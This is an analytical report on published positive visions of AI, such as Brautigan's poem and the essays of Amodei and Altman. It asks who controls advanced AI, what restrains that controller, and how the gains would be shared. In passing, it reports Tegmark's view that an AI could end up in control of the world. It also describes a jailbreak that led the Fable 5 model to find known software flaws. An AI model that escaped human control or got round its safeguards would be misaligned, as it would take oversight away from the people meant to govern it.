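# What positive AI visions assume about who controls the technology

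## What these documents are and how to find what they leave unsaid

A positive vision document is a published text that describes a good future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and invites readers to want it or work towards it. Company leaders, civil servants, novelists and entrants in writing contests have all written them. The texts describe cures for disease, lighter or optional work, cheap energy and better schools. Only some authors discuss who would run the AI systems. In this report, the controller is whoever can decide what the most capable AI systems do, who may use them and when to switch them off.

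At any time, only a few companies or state bodies, called frontier developers, build the most capable AI. Many visions also include a future superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Whoever controlled such a system would have a large advantage in commerce, war and persuasion, and whether the future turned out well would depend partly on how they used it.

### Four kinds of text

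Company essays come from the founders and chief executives of AI developers. They address the general public, though investors, recruits and legislators read them too. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) treats the chief executive's essay as a genre with its own conventions and kind of authority.

Foresight exercises are mostly group work. A research institute or foundation gathers experts, or opens a contest to the public, and asks for an account of the world some years ahead. The readers are largely policymakers, funders and other researchers. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the methods, which run from expert questionnaires to scenario workshops and role-play. Avin notes that deciding whom to invite is difficult, because a narrow group gives a partial view and a very broad one can make the exercise unmanageable.

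Governments publish national strategies, which a ministry or advisory council drafts for the agencies that must carry them out, domestic industry and other governments. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society cautions researchers in *Methodological Pointers* that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites.

Avin lists several ways that the need to entertain readers affects how utopian fiction portrays AI. Writers give machines bodies because bodies are easier to picture than networks. Popular works crowd out other perspectives, and few critics hold novelists to account for misleading forecasts. But fiction can describe daily life in a good future at greater length than any strategy paper can.

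The meaning of an omission depends on the document's genre. A government plan for AI that doesn't name a responsible body leaves out something its readers need, but a poem probably doesn't need to name one.

Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, publicly performed picture of a desirable future reached through science and technology. Jasanoff and Kim introduced the term in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in two countries. In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control and needed "containment", while in South Korea the dominant picture was "atoms for development". These pictures supported very different responses to shocks such as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Jasanoff widened the term in 2015 to include corporations, social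 movements and professional societies, according to *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles on the idea. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, says that one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real, so a chief executive's essay is at most a candidate. Imaginaries matter to the question of control because they help to justify authority but are less explicit than a policy agenda, as the program explains in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*. People who share an imaginary stop noticing parts of it, so the program recommends comparison, since what one group takes for granted another may dispute.

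### What a speaker takes for granted

If a woman says that her brother has stopped smoking, she tells her listener that he does not smoke now and takes it for granted that he used to. Philosophers and linguists call the second piece of information a presupposition, which is something the speaker treats as already settled rather than as the point of the remark. A common way to check for one is the negation test, which involves negating the sentence and seeing what it still implies. "Her brother has not stopped smoking" denies that he has quit but still implies that he smoked before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains the test and its limits.

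The same thing happens in writing about AI. The invented sentence "After the company shares its profits, no family will go hungry" makes a claim about hunger, but its opening clause also assumes that the company will share its profits. That assumption is easy to miss. A critic who replies that some families will still go hungry after the company shares its profits has accepted that it will share them.

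Other assumptions leave no such trace in the wording. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a paper on the philosophy of argument, describes a distinction Ennis drew in 1982 between presuppositions, backups and gap-fillers. A premise makes no sense without its presuppositions. Backups support a stated premise, and gap-fillers are needed for the conclusion to follow. Suppose an author writes that one company will build superintelligence and that everyone will therefore live in comfort. Both claims make sense on their own, but the "therefore" needs a gap-filler, some reason why one company's success would make everyone comfortable.

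Planners look for hidden assumptions to avoid being surprised when one fails. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises in organisations to the failure of an assumption that leaders had not anticipated or had "forgotten" they were making.

### Three assumptions, and three ways of holding an AI system

Under the benevolent-developer assumption, the good outcome depends on a leading developer choosing to act for everyone. If a court or a rival would stop the developer from doing otherwise, the outcome no longer depends on its goodwill.

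Under the cooperative-government assumption, the outcome depends on governments working with each other, or on their using AI power lawfully at home. Governments can do one without the other. For example, two states might keep a treaty on AI weapons while each uses AI to watch its own citizens.

A vision assumes voluntary redistribution if its outcome depends on those who gain most sharing without being compelled. A company's pledge to give away its profits is voluntary redistribution, but a tax is not. A public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens, counts as voluntary only if the law does not require companies to pay into it.

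Distinguishing access, ownership and control makes this easier to see. For example, a bookkeeper who pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant that runs on its maker's computers has access to the system. She owns no shares in the company, so she has no claim on its profits. If the company replaces the model with a version that handles her invoices differently, she has no control because she cannot stop the change or keep the old version.

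Access, ownership and control can each exist without the others. If the bookkeeper buys a few shares in the company, she owns a small part of it but still decides nothing. A manager there may own no shares and never use the assistant, yet have the authority to withdraw it immediately. Open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that others can run it on their own machines, would give the bookkeeper some control. She could keep a copy that nobody else can alter, but she would control only that copy, and the developer would still control any stronger system it built next. An author who promises every person an AI assistant is promising access, which doesn't change who owns or controls the technology.

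### The reading method

The method has four steps, and they work on a ten-page essay as well as on a novel.

1. Name the controller. If the author names nobody, record that and do not guess.
2. Name what restrains the controller. It might be a court, an election, a rival, a treaty, a technical safeguard, or only the controller's own character.
3. Name how the gains travel to everyone else: through wages, lower prices, taxes, dividends or gifts.
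4. Apply the removal test. Take one assumption out of the text and see whether the good outcome still follows from what remains.

An essayist might write, for example, that a company will use superintelligence to cure most cancers and that every patient on Earth will receive treatment within five years. The removal test takes away the assumption of voluntary redistribution, so the company can charge whatever the richest patients will pay. The cures would still exist, but not every patient would receive them. If the essayist adds that a treaty obliges the company to license its drugs at cost, universal treatment depends on governments signing and keeping the treaty rather than on the company's generosity. Because a change like this can make the outcome depend on a different assumption, the test has to be run separately for each of the three assumptions.

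Four grades record the result. The examples below are again invented, and all concern voluntary redistribution.

| Grade | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for | Gives reasons to believe the assumption | "We will share our profits, and our record of giving shows why you can rely on it." |
| Stated without argument | Asserts it and moves on | "We will share our profits." |
| Needed but unsaid | Leaves it out, though the outcome fails without it | "We will prosper, and so everyone will." |
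| Not needed or rejected | Offers another route, or disputes the assumption | "The law should tax our profits, because nobody should depend on our generosity." |

A grade records how openly an author handles an assumption, not whether the assumption is true. A developer may be benevolent even if the author never argues for it, and an author may argue for it at length and still be wrong.

### Reading too much into silence

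The risky grade is "needed but unsaid", because a reader who cares about control will notice every place it goes unmentioned and may mistake each omission for a hidden belief. *Rule 10 for history of philosophy*, advice on reading philosophical texts, warns that what we expect an author to mention depends largely on our own interests. Historians face the same problem when they infer from chroniclers' silence that an event did not happen. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* reports Lange's conclusion that such arguments need judging one by one, with no good general rule except perhaps expertise with the evidence. They are never conclusive, but dismissing them all would be a mistake.

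An assumption is graded "needed but unsaid" only if a sentence in the document promises a good outcome that would be unsupported without that assumption. Redistribution therefore can't get this grade in an essay on cancer research that promises nothing about who will receive the drugs, however little its author writes about money.

The reader then has to look for other ways to fill the gap, because there is usually more than one. A company might behave well because its leaders are good people or because an inspector visits every month. If the author mentions an inspector anywhere, the fair reading is that the inspections explain the good behaviour. If nothing in the text or its setting favours one explanation over another, the reader can conclude only that there is a gap, not what the author believes about it.

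### A poem about machines with no owner

Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" is short enough to take through the whole procedure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took the title of a 2024 essay from it. The Communication Company, a small San Francisco press, first printed the poem in 1967. According to the page *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* in American Dust, an online archive of Brautigan's work, the collection of the same name appeared that April in 1,500 free copies. Brautigan allowed magazines, books and newspapers to reprint the poems as long as the reprints were also free.

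In the poem's three stanzas, Brautigan imagines a meadow where mammals and computers live together, a forest where deer stroll past computers as if they were flowers, and a "cybernetic ecology" where people are free of their labours and back among the animals, with the machines watching over them all.

Brautigan names nobody who built the watching machines, owns them or can switch them off. His grammar helps to hide such people. In the last stanza humans are "joined back to nature" and "returned" to their fellow mammals, but Brautigan doesn't say who joins or returns them. He names an agent only for the watching, which the machines do. An earlier phrase, "mutually programming harmony", hints at shared control, since mammals and computers there program each other, but by the end the machines watch over the humans and not the reverse.

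Only their loving grace restrains Brautigan's machines. In Christian theology, grace is favour that the recipient has not earned and cannot demand, which describes the position of his humans fairly well. They gain free time, but he does not say how food and shelter reach people who no longer work.

Under the removal test, Brautigan's poem does not need to assume a well-meaning developer. The outcome follows without one, because Brautigan tells us that the machines are loving. The claim that somebody must have made them loving would be what Ennis calls a backup, a reason to believe a premise already stated, whereas the removal test looks for gaps between the premises and the outcome. The poem relies instead on the machines' own goodwill, which Brautigan states without argument.

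The poem's vision doesn't depend on cooperative governments either. A reader might ask what happens when two hostile states each own a forest full of computers, but that question comes from the reader's interests, not from anything in the poem.

Redistribution is needed but unsaid in Brautigan's poem. He writes that "we" are free of our labours, but freedom from work is a blessing only to people who can eat without it. If whoever holds what the machines produce keeps it, "we" are not all free in that sense, and the last stanza describes mass unemployment in pleasant surroundings. Taxation could fill the gap, but nothing in the poem points to it. The publisher gave the book away, which suggests sharing through gifts, and machines that provided food out of love would also be sharing without compulsion. The evidence for gifts over taxes, though, comes mostly from the poem's setting.

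Readers have disagreed about how Brautigan meant the poem. Vijay Nambisan, in a 2000 newspaper review that American Dust reproduces, found in it a harmony in which neither humans nor computers try to dominate. He added that computers have since become purely an extension of human power, so being in their care now implies being in their power. Robert Gangewere, who included the poem in a 1972 anthology, called its optimism unusual among American poets, unless the reader detects irony. If the poem is ironic, Brautigan wants readers to reject the watched meadow. The grade for redistribution then changes to rejected, and the poem no longer counts as a positive vision document.

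## Anthropic: Dario Amodei's essays and the coalition of democracies

Unlike Brautigan, Amodei discusses who should control AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he gives control to an alliance of democracies. He returned to the question in two 2026 essays, one on the dangers of AI in January and one on policy in June. Only the 2024 essay is a positive vision document, but he presents the January essay as an account of what humanity must survive to reach the world he described in 2024. With each essay, he placed more conditions on the governments and companies he had relied on at first.

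### What the 2024 essay promises

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that within five to ten years of its arrival, such a system could help defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. These forecasts assume that everything goes right, and he often warns that it may not.

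He is much less confident about politics than about medicine. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature but sees no strong reason to think it will favour peace or democracy, since better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. Somebody therefore has to tilt the outcome. Amodei's proposal is an "entente strategy", a name that Amodei credits in a footnote to a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would take five steps:

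1. Secure the supply chain for powerful AI, above all the advanced chips that train and run it.
2. Scale quickly, so that the coalition gets there first.
3. Block or delay adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. Use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
5. Offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support for the coalition's strategy to promote democracy.

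Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. In his plan, the coalition's adversaries become more isolated as more states accept, until they are better off giving up the contest and accepting the offer themselves. He calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

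### What the entente needs from its members

The plan works only if several governments behave well for a long time, and Amodei gives reasons to expect only some of that behaviour. While the contest lasts, coalition members have a motive to share with newcomers, because each newcomer leaves the adversaries more isolated. That motive weakens once the adversaries have given in. A coalition with military superiority could then raise the price of its medicines or stop supplying them, and the countries outside its core could do little about it.

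Amodei writes that the strategy will require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick, but he doesn't say what would produce them. He comes closest near the end, where he cites the Culture, the utopian society in Iain M. Banks's novels, to suggest that fairness and cooperation win because they draw people onto the same side.

He gives even less attention to how coalition governments would treat their own citizens. Their armies and intelligence services would hold the strongest AI in the world, yet his 2024 essay discusses surveillance and propaganda mainly as tools of autocrats. He does suggest that AI could monitor courts and police for violations of rights and so make constitutions "more self-enforcing". But he calls his ideas for improving democracy somewhat vague and perhaps unrealistic, and a government that wanted to abuse its AI would be unlikely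 to use it to monitor that abuse. The essay's "renaissance of liberal democracy" depends on the assumption that member governments keep within lawful limits. He argues that these governments would cooperate with each other, at least while the contest lasts, but he does not state the assumption that they would use AI lawfully at home.

The AI industry is the third party to the plan. Amodei calls it dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", so he isn't asking readers to trust a single firm, but he says the entente needs close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments. He imagines a world in which "democracies control the most powerful AI" although private companies build it, and he doesn't say who decides when a company and its government disagree. He makes the benevolent-developer assumption when he writes that AI companies "will need to do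 their part", and he gives no reason to believe they will.

### Inequality and income in the 2024 essay

Amodei treats access to new technology separately from income. Within rich countries, he expects access to spread without relying on anyone's generosity, because markets will lower prices, as they did for mobile phones, and voters will demand programmes that give everyone the new treatments.

Amodei worries more about poor countries. He puts yearly output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the United States while doing little for sub-Saharan Africa. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, given a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing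 economies grow by 20% a year. With a constant population, output per person would rise at that rate from $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which would still leave a wide gap with the United States.

Amodei counts on voluntary redistribution for some of this progress, through philanthropy and help from AI developers. He gives moral reasons why the rich should share but no evidence that they will share enough, so the assumption is again unsupported.

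Amodei admits that he has no answer to the question of income. He expects people to keep finding paid work for a while, even when AI does most tasks better, because they will remain relatively good at some of them. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the present economic system will stop making sense. He mentions a large universal basic income, an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to humans, and "Whuffie points", a reputation currency from science fiction. He endorses none of these and says that nobody has yet done a good job of envisioning what will be needed. Since he promises no one an income, he can't be relying on an unstated assumption about who would pay it.

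### January 2026: a ranking of possible abusers

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses appeared in one datacenter around 2027. One answer is that somebody will use them to seize power. He ranks the actors who might do this by how much they worry him.

| Rank | Possible abuser | Amodei's reason | Restraint he proposes |
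|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese Communist Party | It runs an autocracy with high-tech surveillance, and China is second only to the United States in AI | Sell it no chips, chip-making tools or datacenters |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need few operators, so leaders could get round existing safeguards | Treat domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as red lines; put guardrails on autonomous weapons |
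| 3 | Non-democracies with large datacenters | Their governments could seize the datacenters and use the AI inside | Take care before placing very large datacenters there |
| 4 | AI companies | They hold the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users | Watch them closely, and have them publicly renounce certain actions |

The second row is the main change from 2024. Amodei reasons that repression has always needed many people, such as soldiers to fire and clerks to compile lists, and some of them refuse. With an army of autonomous drones, a handful of people could act without anyone else's consent, which he describes as having too few "fingers on the button".

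Surveillance has had a similar natural limit, because nobody could sort through recordings of everyone. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then transcribe them all and infer each citizen's loyalties.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would support new civil liberties legislation, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and oversight of powerful weapons by branches of government other than the executive. He no longer assumes that democracies will use AI lawfully at home, so the grade for that half of the cooperative-government assumption changes from "needed but unsaid" to "rejected". His remedy still relies partly on government, since a legislature has to pass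 the laws and an executive has to obey them.

Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list. He places them last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least suspicious. This is a good reason to fear a company less than a government, but it is less reassuring when the company works closely with a government. Amodei says that the connection between companies and governments is necessary but needs limits. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is enough for firms this powerful.

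Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he now also forecasts its effect on wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output in his day, equivalent to roughly $600 billion now, and Amodei notes that Elon Musk already has about $700 billion. He imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning around $3 trillion a year, with a value of $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He writes that philanthropy can help, but that a problem this large will require government intervention, most naturally through progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. His practical argument to billionaires is that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

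A tax makes redistribution depend on government rather than on voluntary giving. Amodei describes how that could fail. Democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people. If that need disappears, a few very rich people could control policy, and he worries that this is already starting to happen. A legislature they controlled would be unlikely to tax them. He responds that companies should decline to take part in capturing government, that the industry should deal with government on policy rather than political loyalty, and that the rich should recover the sense of obligation that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt. The first and last proposals appeal to the character of the people with the most to gain.

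### June 2026: checks on both

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei states the conclusion that the January ranking pointed towards. He writes that AI will soon be so capable that he worries it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks and balances. His precedents for companies with too much power are the American industrialists of the Gilded Age and the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state.

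For companies the check is regulation on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft. Anthropic had until then campaigned mainly for transparency laws, which oblige developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party for every model above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers:

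- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over the AI
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't say what those protections would be.

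Amodei proposes several checks on governments. Courts or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and the law would ban such weapons at home. Congress would stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies for surveillance and law enforcement. Anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the state would have a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the government's, though this right would not give them control over the AI.

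Members of the coalition have more duties in Amodei's 2026 essay than in his 2024 one. They would share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and cooperate on economic support for displaced workers. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards like those Amodei wants in the United States. In 2024 a country earned the coalition's benefits by supporting its strategy, but in 2026 it must also meet a standard for how it treats its own people. Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a member had broken that standard. Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and a small ally could not realistically expel the country that makes the best models.

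The June essay leaves redistribution mostly to the state. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei expects many people to need long-term income support, and he suggests paying for it with taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. If those taxes pass, there is no need to assume that income within a country will be redistributed voluntarily.

### Two objections to the coalition

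The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the entente in the month Amodei proposed it. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He considers the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as humans, a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West scales quickly, he argues, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. The AI itself would then end up in control, rather than a democracy or an autocracy.

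Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Regulators require jet engines to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failure per hour of operation, and Tegmark wants comparable numerical guarantees before anyone deploys AGI. Standards for potentially uncontrollable systems would cover development as well as release.

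The disagreement depends mainly on how likely the winner of the race is to keep control of what it builds. If control is very likely, the main danger is that an autocracy wins, but if it is very unlikely, the winner's form of government hardly matters. Amodei set out his side in January, without naming Tegmark. He considers AI turning against humans a real risk but rejects the argument from first principles that this is inevitable, or even probable. He also thinks a halt could not hold, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could force them to stop. He prefers to deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

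This reply works better against a proposal for a unilateral halt than against Tegmark's point about racing. A government denied chips may well hurry, and Amodei accepts that chips can be withheld for only a few years before China makes its own. But Tegmark's plan also relies on cooperative governments. He expects the United States and China to adopt strict standards separately, out of self-interest, and later to press other countries to follow. A government would hold AGI back out of self-interest only if it shared his estimate of the danger.

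By June 2026 Amodei had moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's position, since both now compared AI to aircraft and wanted legally binding standards. They still differ on whether a developer may proceed by default. Tegmark would not let a developer of AGI proceed until it has shown that the system is safe. Amodei would let a developer release a model after testing unless the government found an unacceptable risk, and the government could block only the release, not the training.

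The second objection concerns the line between democracies and autocracies. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to the January essay, argues that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, whereas foreigners should judge a country by whether it attacks others. By that measure, the article considers the United States the more dangerous side, citing wars, coups and threats from Vietnam to Greenland. It also faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, its rival sees this as aggression and arms too, and both end up less safe.

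Amodei's fear of China rests on what an autocracy could do with a lead in AI, rather than on China's record abroad. He argues that a state with a sufficient lead could dominate any other, "similar to a war between humans and mice", and that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so an early lead might become permanent. An autocracy with such a lead could extend its form of government to the rest of the world. But the same reasoning applies to any country with the lead, including one that does not repress its own people.

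Amodei offers little on aggression by democracies. He says that certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity, but the duties he listed for coalition members in June do not include a promise not to attack other countries. The only answer to the security dilemma in the three essays is for democracies to stay ahead.

Current Affairs is less fair about money. The critic claims that Amodei's answer to inequality is for the rich to give their wealth away, and dismisses it with "fat chance", but leaves out the progressive taxation he calls for in the same essay. The criticism fits Amodei's passages on Rockefeller and Carnegie much better than it fits his economic programme as a whole.

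### Anthropic and its own government

In 2024 Amodei had put AI companies and democratic governments on the same side, but from February 2026 his company and the United States government were in open conflict. Adam Conner writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, that the administration retaliated after Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. The administration then fought in federal court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that the government regards as a security threat. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

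One opinion published with Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the feud to Anthropic's attempt to insist on safeguards for military uses of its Claude AI models. If that is right, Anthropic was trying to limit a democratic government by contract, weeks after its chief executive had publicly argued that such limits were necessary. Contracts are a fragile restraint in a competitive industry because they limit the government only if rival developers insist on similar terms.

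The conflict widened in June. On 9 June, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public while continuing to offer Mythos, a version without the safeguards, only to trusted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

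The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to find a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government didn't publish its reasoning.

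The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lawyers at Steptoe report these conditions: Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, and the department's AI laboratory tested the company's new safety filter.

For nearly three weeks, the Commerce Department decided who could use one of the world's most capable AI systems. This gave it an important kind of control, though Anthropic had built the models and still held them. The order also conflicted with the idea of an entente, because the United States, the coalition's leading member, withdrew an incentive for cooperation from its allies along with everyone else. British government evaluators had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet by Anthropic's account the order covered foreigners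 of every nationality, including citizens of allied democracies.

None of this proves that the government acted in bad faith. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump administration, told Steptoe's readers that he did not know whether the motive was a legal campaign against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

Even so, the firm's lawyers quote him as calling the move "simply cartoonish." Conner's article for the Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The episode does show how much discretion the executive had. It acted ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

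Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a wider "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules. OpenAI, for example, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that Anthropic could have avoided the crisis by handling its political communication differently. If so, access to a frontier model depended partly on how well its maker got on with the administration.

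In its statement, Anthropic still held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said that this order met none of those principles. The June events show what the blocking power Amodei proposes would look like without its protections. Conner imagines the administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. He proposes mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override, which are more specific than anything in Amodei's essay.

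By October the government had still not published its framework for frontier models. One question Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions* is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the leading member of an entente forbade such sharing, the entente could not deliver what Amodei promises to the other members.

### Anthropic's restraints on itself

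If governments can't be fully trusted with AI, much depends on what restrains the developer. One internal restraint Amodei mentions in June is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets safety requirements for the company's future models. He notes that such frameworks are much easier to change than legislation, which makes them adaptable but also means the company can loosen its own rules. Another is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he describes as an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. He does not say whether the Trust's members can dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, or whether shareholders can overrule them. Those powers would determine whether the Trust restrains Anthropic's leaders or merely advises them, so his description gives readers little reason to rely on it. But he also wants the industry to find mechanisms that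 "go further", and his case for outside tests and a government power to block releases assumes that a company's own arrangements may fail. By June 2026, he rejects the benevolent-developer assumption he had stated without argument in 2024.

In January Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to matching employees' donations. This redistribution is voluntary. Amodei names no recipients or deadline for the founders' gifts and mentions no penalty for founders who change their minds.

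The pledge is large by ordinary standards, but Amodei also forecasts personal fortunes in the trillions. A founder with $1 trillion who gave away 80% would keep $200 billion and choose who received the other $800 billion. Under a tax, elected legislators would make that choice. Amodei bases the essay's economic programme on taxation, so it does not depend on the founders keeping their promise. If they broke it, though, the causes they would have funded would lose a great deal.

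A promise to give away wealth also doesn't settle who controls the AI, because a founder could donate most of his shares and still run the company. Amodei writes that those at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the 80% figure applies only to the wealth.

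## OpenAI: Sam Altman's essays and the public wealth fund

In 2021 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a tax to share out AI wealth, almost five years before Amodei called for one. Large companies would have had to hand over shares every year. His account of how ordinary people will gain from AI has since changed. In 2024 and 2025 he wrote mostly about making AI cheap enough for everyone to use. OpenAI revived the idea of a fund for all citizens in April 2026, but left open who would pay into it.

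### The 2021 plan: a tax paid in shares

Altman (2021) named his essay "Moore's Law for Everything" after the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He imagines housing, food, clothing and education halving in price at the same pace for decades, because AI and robots will do the work that makes them expensive. He writes that people can afford a good life if they acquire more money or if prices fall. He expects AI to lower prices by itself but not to give everyone more money, because power will shift from labour to capital. Unless public policy adapts, he writes, "most people will end up worse off than they are today".

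His remedy is an American Equity Fund with two sources of income:

- Companies above a certain valuation would give the fund 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares.
- Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year, in dollars.

Every citizen over 18 would receive dollars and shares each year, to use however they liked. Altman prefers a tax on shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, and because citizens who own shares will want the companies to do well. For land, he borrows the nineteenth-century economist Henry George's argument that a plot's value comes mostly from the transport, shops and people around it, so the owner should share that value with the society that created it.

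Altman estimates that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. His assumptions give nearly that figure:

1. American companies are worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion.
2. Both double in ten years, to $160 trillion in total.
3. The tax itself lowers values by 15%, to $136 trillion.
4. A 2.5% tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
5. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each, of which about $8,500 comes as shares and $5,100 as dollars.

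The estimate is slightly high because it includes the value of all American companies, although small ones would be exempt. The full dividend could also take more than a decade to arrive. To soften the transition, Altman would apply the full 2.5% only after the economy had grown by 50% from the day the law passed, and he notes that the last such increase took 13 years. At that pace, Americans would still receive a reduced dividend after ten years. Reaching the full rate within a decade would require average growth of about 4.1% a year, which Altman thinks AI will easily deliver.

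This redistribution is compulsory, and Altman plans for companies that try to avoid the tax. A company that moved abroad would still owe it if it earned enough of its revenue in America, and a large private company could delay payment only for a limited time. He rejects the assumption that redistribution will be voluntary and relies on Congress instead. He thinks Congress would act because the fund would be so popular that its early supporters would become popular too. But Amodei later worried that a few very rich people could come to control policy. If they did, popularity might not be enough, so the timing of the law would matter a great deal.

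The tax would change who owns American companies much more than who controls them. If a company issued 2.5% of its value in new shares each year for ten years, its other shareholders would end up owning about 78% of it. Citizens, if they kept all their shares, would own the other 22%, split into very small holdings. Altman doesn't say whether those shares would carry votes, or who would run the AI systems that produce the wealth. He only calls for strong government leadership to keep the desire for higher share prices from crowding out human rights or the environment. People outside the United States would get no dividend, though they might benefit from cheaper goods.

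### Cheap intelligence in place of a dividend

The tax is missing from Altman's next major essay, "The Intelligence Age", of September 2024. He promises "shared prosperity to a degree that seems unimaginable today" (quoted in Losey, 2024) and adds that everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) highlights his concession that distribution might go wrong. Without enough infrastructure, he writes, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people". He proposes to avoid this by building more chips and energy supply to drive down the cost of compute, the processing power that AI needs. The technology writer M.G. Siegler considered this the real substance of the essay, though Altman had buried it.

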